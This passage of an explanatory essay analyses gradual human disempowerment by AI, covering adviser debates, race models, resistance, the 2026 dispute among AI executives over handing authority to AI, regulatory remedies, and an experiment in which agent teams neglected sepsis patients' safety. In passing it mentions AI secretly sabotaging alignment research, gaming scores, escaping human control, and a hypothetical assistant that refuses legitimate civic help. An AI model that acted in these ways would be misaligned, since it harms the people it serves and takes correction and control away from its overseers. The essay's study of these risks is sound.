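In the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one sceptical commenter argued that people's self-interest would protect them. Before a board voted to let AI run a company with no way to overrule it, the directors and large shareholders would ask their own AI advisers what would happen. If the advisers predicted that shareholders would lose control, the shareholders could vote against the plan or sue. They wouldn't need an agreement with rival companies, because they would only be protecting their own power. If a few institutions went wrong anyway, everyone else could take them to court.

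The sceptic accepts that many people might be deceived. The argument requires only that some powerful people ask for advice before their own institutions mislead them. It therefore supports Davidson's conclusion that somebody would keep power, but it gives little reason to think that people without shares or board seats would keep theirs.

A defender of the paper answered that anyone who stopped to ask would fall behind competitors. AI might simulate a board meeting in seconds, while a real one takes hours or weeks to arrange. But shareholders could let AI run the company from day to day and seek advice only on whether they could still replace it. The sceptic wasn't proposing that people approve every decision.

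The two then argued about a contest between two teams, each made up of people and an AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the defender expected A to win and its people to lose control. The sceptic replied that B's AI could gain power in all the same ways and obey its people about how to use it in the end. If AI is reliably obedient, the condition puts B at almost no disadvantage, and B wins about half the time.

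If AI isn't reliably obedient, B has to spend time on safety. In the sceptic's example, B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. It spends one month making its AI trustworthy, so it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 1/3. If the safety work succeeds half the time, the probability that B wins with its people in control is 1/6, down from 1/2.

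The sceptic treats this as a one-time loss, whereas the defender expects safety work to keep taking time. If each new generation of AI requires another month of it, then after three generations B has used up the largest lead it could have started with and can't win. How much protection advisers offer therefore depends partly on whether alignment stays solved once someone has solved it, as in the disagreement between Christiano and Critch about firms.

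People can also hear a warning and go ahead anyway. Krueger's example of a leader who accepts a century of power and lets an AI take over afterwards doesn't involve any deception. Davidson considers a similar bargain in which a group raises its relative status by 5% over 20 years and accepts an additional 1% risk of catastrophe after that. If 20 groups each add an independent 1% risk that affects everybody, the total risk is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Their gains in status would mostly cancel out, because they can't all rise relative to one another. Davidson doubts that most people would accept this bargain once they expected very long and comfortable lives.

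Even obedient AI could offer bargains of this kind. A defender of the paper imagined an AI telling its owner that it could build a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. An owner under pressure might accept. If each successor made the same offer and the chances were independent, the probability that all of the first seven were aligned would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

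Advisers also have to be willing to give bad news. Arguing against his own view as strongly as he can, Davidson describes companies that stop selling truthful AI on some topics because its answers make them and their customers look bad. People who still use truthful AI warn everyone else, who take the warnings as personal attacks. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he expected, but still thinks it unlikely. AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and this truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would also have strong reasons to want honest models for themselves.

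One commenter pointed out that political leaders often choose bad advisers today. Davidson replied that AI advisers would be more likely to warn people adequately about death than about a future that was merely much worse than it could have been. Relative disempowerment might therefore get fewer warnings than absolute disempowerment. Another reply described a hypothetical assistant that tells a citizen only a massive reform of government would prevent disempowerment. The assistant then says its government-approved safeguards forbid it to help destabilise the government, and offers mental health advice instead.

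Finally, people who agree that they should cooperate may not agree on the terms. Krueger points out that there is often no clearly correct way to divide the gains. Suppose two countries would be better off by a total of 100 if both slowed down. The leading country wants 80 because it would give up its lead, while the other wants 50 because the deal needs both of them. Even if excellent advisers told both countries that almost any split would be better than racing, the countries might still race while they argued about the split.

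Checking that the other side has kept its promise is also difficult. Davidson imagines a request for one country's AI to inspect another's for hidden instructions. The second country refuses because the inspecting system might steal its secrets, and nobody can rule that out without first inspecting that system too.

These replies show how well-informed people could make bad choices. They don't fully explain how everyone could lose, because if AI were reliably obedient, the winner of a race would still be a person or a group of people. The winners would be disempowered too only if AI were imperfect, leaders couldn't steer their institutions, or leaders knowingly gave up control of the future.

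### If the advisers plan poorly

An honest adviser can still be wrong about the combined effect of many decisions. Suppose a government hands 1,000 decisions to AI over 20 years, and before each one a minister asks whether it threatens the government's control. The accurate answer might be "hardly at all" every time. To warn about the combined effect, an adviser would have to predict how officials, companies and voters would adapt over two decades. A myopic adviser would have no reason to raise the subject unless someone asked.

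This kind of forecasting is hard to learn because the results take a long time to arrive. METR's measurements already show that models do better on work that people can check than on work that needs judgement. Another participant in the discussion of the paper suggested that companies might build AI that does most profitable jobs well but can't work out problems like gradual disempowerment.

AI assistants that plan poorly could still give useful advice about the near future. They could find a clause on page 600 of a merger agreement that removes the shareholders' veto, or help someone appeal against a benefits decision. An assistant capable of simple arithmetic could have told an Australian why the government's debt calculation was wrong. Such advice protects particular rights while courts and elections still work, but it might not reveal that people were slowly losing the ability to use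 them.

On the other hand, people would need such warnings less if AI planned poorly, because institutions would still depend on human planners. Warnings matter most if AI can run an institution well from year to year but can't predict how the institution will change over the long term. AI could have the first ability without the second because a supply-chain system gets data within days on whether the parts arrived, while it takes years for anyone to find out whether the company has stopped responding to people. In that case, people would have to produce the long-range warnings themselves.

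### Can people fix a slow problem as it appears?

Davidson would leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. An AI takeover or a coup might become obvious only when it was too late, and powerful opponents would resist attempts to stop it. Gradual disempowerment would happen more slowly and, without deliberate sabotage, nobody would be hiding it. Researchers could study it as it happened, with help from better AI than they have now. If everyone were about to lose the means to meet even basic needs, they would have a very strong reason to act.

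Davidson also doubts that AI would stay moderately misaligned for long. In three years, a million AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, would do the equivalent of 300 million years of human thinking about alignment. If they were aligned enough to help, each improvement would make the next easier. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be a conventional AI takeover. Davidson also considers systems that aim for high scores without either helping or sabotaging the work, but thinks people would probably notice the problem and try to correct it.

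Davidson takes two possible exceptions seriously. Alignment might get harder as AI and its work become more complicated, or society might learn how to align AI and choose not to.

The larger difficulty is that this argument depends on AI that can do long, open-ended research extremely well. If language models never learn to plan such work, there will not be large numbers of fast AI researchers to fix their faults. Weak planning would make a takeover less likely, but it would also remove Davidson's main reason for expecting moderate misalignment to be temporary. Companies could keep using systems with known defects for decades, as they do with other software.

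People would also have to notice that they were losing their agency. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux asks how they would know that this was starting. Most of the indicators needed to detect it don't exist yet, and noticing may not be enough. Duvenaud said on Wiblin's podcast that the aristocrats who lost ground to industrialists could see it happening.

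The cost of reversing a decision may grow faster than the harm the decision causes. Suppose a ministry saves 10 million a year by using software that causes 2 million in harm the first year and 2 million more each year after that. From the sixth year, the annual harm exceeds the saving. Meanwhile, experienced officials retire and other agencies connect their systems to the software, so going back costs 5 million for each year it has been in use.

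If ministers count only the next four years, then after t years switching back gains them 8t − 20 million and costs 5t million. They switch back after seven years, when the gain is 36 million and the cost is 35 million. But if the cost rises by 10 million a year, it always exceeds the gain, and they never switch back. Ministers who counted the next ten years would gain 20t + 10 million and would switch back after the first year. A slow problem can therefore go unfixed even when it is visible and harmful, because fixing it isn't worthwhile for the people in office.

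These figures assume that the harm never becomes a scandal and that nobody finds a cheaper way to reverse the change. Reversal would cost a ministry much less if it had kept a small human team practised in the work. Still, waiting is safe only if reversal stays affordable until people are ready to pay for it. Jedlička points out that societies often get stuck with an inferior technology because of money already spent, established routines and the need to stay compatible with what others use. The US had more than 20 incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War, and the Union victory strongly influenced which became the standard.

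### Would people fight back?

Jedlička nevertheless thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment make the process look too smooth, because they include only the feedback that makes things worse. He calls this technological determinism, because in them technology drives events and people mostly watch. Workers who lose their jobs might instead form unions and parties, elect new governments or break machines.

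People have often resisted new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI, and activists held hunger strikes against AI development. Jedlička suggests that today's threatened workers may organise more effectively because many are highly skilled. But he also expects some people whose incomes depend on AI to form an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists".

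People may even act before the technology arrives. A prediction that AI will take over could lead them to restrict it, so that the prediction never comes true. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development. The result could differ between the US, China and the European Union, which have different laws and institutions. This counts against the assumption that disempowerment would be worldwide. One country might also keep skills that another had lost, so the second could relearn them later.

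Whether public resistance stops the loss of influence depends on how quickly people lose it and how much they can win back. Suppose competition takes 3 of people's 100 points of influence each year, while people use protests, votes and lawsuits to win back a fifth of everything lost so far. The loss stops at 15 points, because a fifth of 15 is 3. But people with less influence are also less able to resist. Suppose they win back a fifth of the loss, multiplied by the fraction of influence they still have. The loss then stops at about 18 points. The most they can win back is 5 points a year, when half their influence is gone, so if competition took 6 points a year, they would eventually lose everything.

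Jedlička's criticism shows that forecasts of gradual disempowerment should account for how the public would respond, not just extend present trends. It doesn't show that the response would be strong enough, early enough or directed at the right target. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived effect. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that past societies' recoveries may give false comfort because people remember the societies that survived.

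Timing also matters, because strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted police to contain an uprising that comes once workers are no longer needed, though Jedlička thinks they discuss conflict too briefly. If AI never learned to plan, resistance would be much more likely to succeed than under full automation.

### The case for handing over power on purpose

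Resistance would be a mistake if AI made better decisions than people and used its power for their benefit. Davidson thinks this could well be true. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and keeping them in charge of everything might be like leaving big decisions to a ten-year-old. A person with an aligned AI might also get more of what they want by giving it more freedom, as a patient may get healthier by letting a surgeon decide where to cut.

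The surgeon comparison also shows what a safe handover needs. Patients choose their surgeons, can usually get a second opinion, and take back control when they wake up. Davidson wants strong evidence of deep alignment before anything comparable happens with AI. People could lose little by delegating a task they can check and take back. Delegating the power to decide what they may take back is much riskier, because a mistake could be permanent.

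AI company leaders argued about this in public in November 2026. The argument began in October, when Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls companies and governments, because people thought it inevitable rather than good. He published the lecture on 18 November as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), presenting it as his personal view and not OpenAI's.

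*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) described a similar resignation among people in San Francisco. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option after superintelligence. He most feared that everyone might die.

Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their argument resembles the one for self-driving cars, that insisting on a human driver starts to look unethical if there is statistical evidence that a machine causes fewer deaths. Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical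 cases" over to AI, and that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Rival executives had already spoken against a handover, though they did not name Anthropic. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trained its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

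Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often clearly desirable to let it do a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, to limit job losses or AI's ability to build stronger AI.

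Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about this. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts Amodei himself, arguing that it is reasonable to infer from his writing that he supports a handover to AI and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover.

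Nearly everyone in the dispute rejected government by AI, at least in public, but gradual disempowerment concerns what happens when people reject it and still delegate tasks to AI. A government could let AI draft its budget, predict the effects, answer legislators' questions and carry out the result, and each would count as a task. Legislators would still hold the final vote, but they might have no practical way to write a different budget. Similarly, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. This makes people's ability to check and redirect the work more important than who formally approves it, though it doesn't mean that Claude governs Anthropic.

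Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that AI companies know a handover is unpopular but have no better plan for superintelligence. He argues that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Not building it would rule out the handover that Ball and Teslo describe, but wouldn't by itself stop companies and governments from delegating one task after another to the systems they already have.

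## What would reduce the risk

Kulveit and colleagues observe that fears of misuse and sudden takeover have motivated most work on existential risk from AI. Much of it is meant to keep systems honest or detect whether they are planning against people. A perfect detector of hostile plans would find nothing at the ten firms that drop human review, because none of their systems has such a plan. It would also have found nothing in Robodebt, whose software only divided incomes by 26. Detectors are still worth having, since a government that hands over its army one decision at a time would need to know what the systems running the army intended. But they don't weaken competition, make supervisors more attentive or give workers back the power to strike.

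Keeping models poor at planning would reduce part of the risk. It would slow the delegation to AI of long, open-ended work that is hard to check, so people would keep those jobs and some of the leverage they bring. But it would do little to slow the automation of benefit claims, pricing or recommendations.

Limiting how well AI models can plan would hurt everyone who would have benefited from better planners, including patients waiting for new drugs. The limit would also be hard to keep, because a developer that held its models back would lose customers to one that didn't. So developers would need a rule that bound all of them.

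### Rules that bind every rival

In the essay on robust agent-agnostic processes, Critch describes two ways to intervene. One is to give every AI system and company a strong preference against pushing people aside. The other is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

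A fine is the simplest way to reduce the pressure on firms to drop human review. In the example of the ten firms, a firm that drops review ends up 2.5 units better off than if it had kept it, whatever the others do. If the government imposed a 3-unit fine for dropping review, a firm that dropped it would end up 0.5 units worse off than if it had kept it.

| Other firms that drop review | Result of keeping review | Result of dropping it, no fine | Result of dropping it, fine of 3 |
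|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 9 | −4.5 | −2 | −5 |

With the fine, a firm does better by 0.5 units in every row if it keeps review. Any fine above 2.5 units would make keeping review the better choice. If all ten firms keep review, nobody pays the fine and each firm ends at 0, compared with −2 if they had all dropped it. Taxpayers pay for the inspectors. If the inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 10 units, which may be more than a small firm can pay.

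Liability could work without a regulator. A firm that drops review gains 2.5 units and costs the other nine 4.5 units in total, so it would be better off keeping review if it had to compensate them for more than about 56% of their loss. But the injured firms would have to prove who caused the harm, which is difficult when several rivals have each made the market slightly less reliable. Courts are even less likely to award damages for a small reduction in humanity's influence, since no single person could show a loss.

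A tax can reduce automation without banning it. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of layoffs, each automated job reduces demand by ℓ, and the firm's competitors bear ℓ(1 − 1/N) of that loss, where N is the number of firms. A tax of that amount on each automated job would bring automation down to the level that is best for the firms' owners. In their example with ten firms, the tax would be 0.35 × 0.9, or about 32% of a wage. The remaining automation may still be too high for workers to keep their bargaining power.

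These remedies also become harder to maintain as AI improves. If the gain from dropping review rises from 3 to 4.5 units, the fine has to rise above 4. Once the gain exceeds 5 units, the total harm to all ten firms, the rule would protect only people outside the industry. The firms would do better without it and could lobby against it together.

### What happens when one rival is outside the rule

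Suppose nine of the firms are in the country that imposes the fine, and the tenth is abroad. The tenth drops review and ends at 2.5, while the others end at −0.5. None of the nine gains by dropping review at home. But if moving abroad costs 2 units, a firm that moves and drops review ends 0.5 units better off than if it had stayed. All nine have this reason to move, and once they have all moved, each ends at −2 − 2 = −4, worse than if the government had never made the rule.

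The rule can fail even if nobody moves. If the foreign firm starts with a tenth of the market and its output grows 10% faster than its rivals' each quarter, it will have half the market in just under six years, and the rule will cover only the other half.

The government could charge the foreign firm 3 units for selling to its citizens without human review. This works while the firm needs those customers. It wouldn't work on automated companies that traded mainly with one another, as in Critch's Production Web.

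Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to "serve mostly as stopgaps". These limits include requirements for human oversight, bans on AI owning assets, taxes on AI income, and fines like the one in the example. They warn that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. They also point out that the more value is lost to a limit, the more a company gains by getting round it. Still, a stopgap could give people time to find something better.

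### Proposals to slow the leading companies

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies described their companies as being in the same position as the ten firms. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because these tools don't yet exist. It doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. The letter had 1,134 signatures when *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on it, and later had 1,171. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

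On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier AI companies. The law would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how quickly AI can be used to improve AI, and the overall pace of frontier development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases.

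Amodei opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He also hopes competition can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says these companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. This takes much less effort than regulation, but the evidence is mostly his own account, and it works only on companies that need to attract people.

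A mandatory wait between generations of AI models could give people a useful amount of extra time. If each generation takes six months to build with help from the previous one, a 90-day wait would stretch this to about nine months, so eight generations would take six years instead of four. Users would get better models later, and AI companies would lose income. But the wait wouldn't stop an insurer from replacing its claims staff with a model already on sale. It would reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment only if people used the extra time to strengthen their institutions.

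David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are meant to restrain. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs but that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. For example, a $2 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% at one that earns $10 million. A law could exempt small companies, but VandeHei and Allen note that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and modify them.

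Others want regulation but don't trust the industry to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial races make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also argues against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. One worry is that companies would choose lenient auditors. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic proposal would have dealt with this by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

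Capture would be especially harmful here because driving out small competitors would give a few large companies more influence over everyone else. It might weaken the race, though, because a few large companies can agree on a pace more easily than many small ones.

The plan has not yet produced any binding rules. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen report that there were no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject.

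### Making human review more than a formality

Laws that require human review are meant to keep people in control of individual decisions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

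These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, policing and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties on human oversight are otherwise unchanged. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the law makes excessive demands on high-risk systems and that the postponement only provided more time.

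The European Commission estimates that complying with the EU AI Act will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). Careful review can cost far more. Suppose software decides 2,000 benefit claims a day, and checking one properly takes ten minutes. A reviewer who works seven hours a day can check 42, so the office would need 48 reviewers, who would cost €2.4 million a year at €50,000 each. The office could save nearly all of this by hiring two people to click "approve" a thousand times a day each, and its records would still show that a person had reviewed every decision.

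The Act also leaves out many of the decisions that matter for gradual disempowerment. Its high-risk list doesn't include a manufacturer's use of AI to choose suppliers. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it might not have covered Robodebt's income averaging either.

A reviewer can correct an error only if they notice it, have the authority to overrule the system, and act while the decision is still reversible. Suppose reviewers notice 60% of errors, feel able to object to half of those, and object in time in 80% of those cases. They would correct 24% of all errors (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8). Training them to notice 90% of errors would raise the total only to 36%. An employer could improve all three rates by showing reviewers the evidence before the system's answer, not penalising them for slow or unpopular decisions, and delaying actions such as debt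 collection until the review is finished.

Organisations also need staff who can do the work without the system. In the earlier example of a ministry whose software became more harmful each year, ministers who looked only four years ahead never switched back if the cost of doing so rose by 10 million a year. Suppose the ministry had spent 1 million a year on a team that kept processing some cases by hand, and this had held the cost of switching back at 10 million. The same ministers would have switched back after four years. But a ministry short of money will be tempted to cut the team long before anyone needs it.

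Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that work on long-term problems, so that their funding doesn't depend on yearly budget decisions. Legislators could change these budgets only by a supermajority. The law would also reserve some major decisions for people, because Sahoo argues that people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it. Sahoo doesn't claim that people would decide better. These measures would deliberately make government slower and more expensive, and the protected budgets could preserve useless agencies as well as useful ones.

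In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without any remedy, and in 25 to 35 years with weaker remedies, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. These figures illustrate how a remedy might delay the loss without preventing it, but they don't show how much time people have, because they come from a model and not from measurements of real institutions.

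### Replacing the leverage that work used to provide

Even excellent reviewers couldn't give workers back the bargaining power that comes from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI income progressively to give people money and subsidise human work in important sectors.

Subsidies protect jobs most cheaply when workers cost only slightly more than the software that could replace them. The clerk in the earlier example costs $60,000 a year and the software $55,000, so a subsidy of just over $5,000 a year saves the job. If the software's price falls to $5,000, the subsidy has to exceed $55,000, and taxpayers pay almost the whole cost of employing the clerk. The clerk still has an income and may keep useful skills, but a strike would no longer threaten the employer, who could replace the clerk with software for $5,000. The clerk's leverage would depend on voters' willingness to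 keep paying for the subsidy.

A scheme like Davidson's would give everyone a share of the capital, and existing owners would pay for it. The result would depend largely on whether people could sell their shares. If 5% of the remaining holders sold all their shares each year, fewer than half would still own any after 14 years. If nobody could sell, ownership would stay broad, but people couldn't use their shares to pay for an emergency. People would also need voting rights, because a fund that paid dividends while its managers voted all the shares would give them income without much influence. Millidge's history of the landed aristocracy suggests that even large owners can lose their share of the economy when it changes quickly.

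Neither remedy works if the state stops enforcing it, so people also need a way to influence the state. Political institutions move slowly, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and may not keep up with AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, and requirements that AI-written laws stay understandable to people. But they warn that direct democracy might make the state more vulnerable to harmful cultural changes, since a persuasive campaign could change the law before people had time to reconsider.

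"Gradual Disempowerment" also suggests better forecasting, for example through conditional prediction markets. Traders bet on what will happen if a policy passes, and get their money back if it doesn't. These markets could give voters a useful estimate of a policy's effects next year. They would be less useful for slow losses of influence, because a bet on whether people could still overrule a ministry's software in 2050 would tie up the traders' money for 24 years.

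AI delegates could represent people who don't have time to follow every decision. A delegate might read a 400-page planning proposal, ask its owner about the two points that affect her, and negotiate with other people's delegates overnight. The state could pay for everyone's delegate so that rich people didn't have much better ones. But in Paliskara and colleagues' experiment, agents serving separate users coordinated less well than a single agent serving everyone, so delegates would need clear rules for reaching agreements.

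AI delegates would also have to represent people accurately. Suppose 51% of voters support a proposal and every voter lets a delegate vote for them. If the delegates misread 4% of voters on each side, the errors mostly cancel and the proposal still wins with about 50.9%. If the delegates all run on the same model and misread 4% of supporters but no opponents, it gets 49% and loses. Small errors in a widely used model could therefore decide a close vote, and voters who had stopped following politics might never notice.

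Sahoo suggests limiting how far losses spread between the economy and the state, for example by restricting capital movements and political spending by companies. In the earlier example, each loss in one domain caused a loss half as large in the other, for a total of about 13 points in the economy and 7 in the state. If the limits reduced the effect from a half to a quarter, the totals would be about 11 and 3. The limits would protect the state well, but most of the economic loss would remain. They would also restrict political speech, and a government could abuse them to silence its critics.

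### Giving someone responsibility for a team of AI systems

Groups of AI systems can cause harm even when they aren't competing and each behaves well alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model, using five models from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. In the main experiments, each team's manager divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers did one part each.

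In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the finished software on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

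The agents had to choose between money and lives, because catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 of every 100 patients, which would cost an average of (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100, or $1,445 per patient. The researchers measured what proportion of the cases the software caught, usually over about 30 runs of each arrangement.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's software missed about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28 than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

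More capable models didn't always do worse in teams. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Teams recommended more misinformation than single agents, but the gap was only three points for Mythos Preview, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave just by testing one agent or by testing the team on a different task.

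The researchers then looked for the cause of the gap in the sepsis task. Another model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Some agents saw a problem and ignored it or treated it as another agent's responsibility. This is called diffusion of responsibility, and it also happens in groups of people.

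The table shows how much safer each arrangement was than an ordinary team, across all five models combined. The last column shows how much of that improvement came from testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
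| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole system and able to change any file, including other agents' work. Before dividing up the task, the manager wrote the safety document, which set out what the finished system had to achieve. The document didn't make agents test more, but it seems to have made them more cautious. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable remedy, although with Opus 4.6 it only partly closed the gap in the news task.

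Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review one another's work didn't consistently help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The improvement from the group chat was small enough to be due to chance. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap either.

Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that teams need both awareness of the overall safety goal and the authority to pursue it. Human reviewers probably need both too, but the experiment didn't test people or models from other companies. The researchers also treated a single agent's choice as the right balance between safety and cost, which is easier to defend for sepsis than for many government decisions. The remedy also requires someone who can appoint a safety lead. The owner of one company can do that, but nobody could appoint one for ten competing firms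 unless the firms agreed or a government made them accept it.

### Aligning whole systems of people and AIs

Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which would study how to preserve human values and influence in a whole society of interacting people, institutions and AI systems. It might draw on ecology, institutional economics and complex systems research. Improving each part separately may not be enough, because a remedy in one domain can create a problem in another. For example, benefits can make people depend on the state, and giving the state more control over harmful media makes it easier for the state to manipulate people.

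Critch treats part of this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that would lead self-interested people to produce a desired outcome. The fine for dropping human review is a small example, in which the designer knows the ten firms, their gains and the harm they cause, and can calculate that the fine must exceed 2.5 units. Nobody has comparable figures for a whole economy. Critch says researchers still need to work out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in each industry, and what evidence would persuade its companies that a new arrangement was more cooperative.

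Research on reducing this risk is much less developed than work on individual AI systems or small teams. Srinivasan and colleagues had a numerical measure of safety, a single agent to compare each team with, and enough runs to test several remedies. Researchers can't run a society through the same decade 30 times, and people disagree about what a society should be aligned with. Kulveit and colleagues say there isn't yet a compelling vision of how highly capable AI could be part of society while people kept meaningful influence. Their website adds that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.
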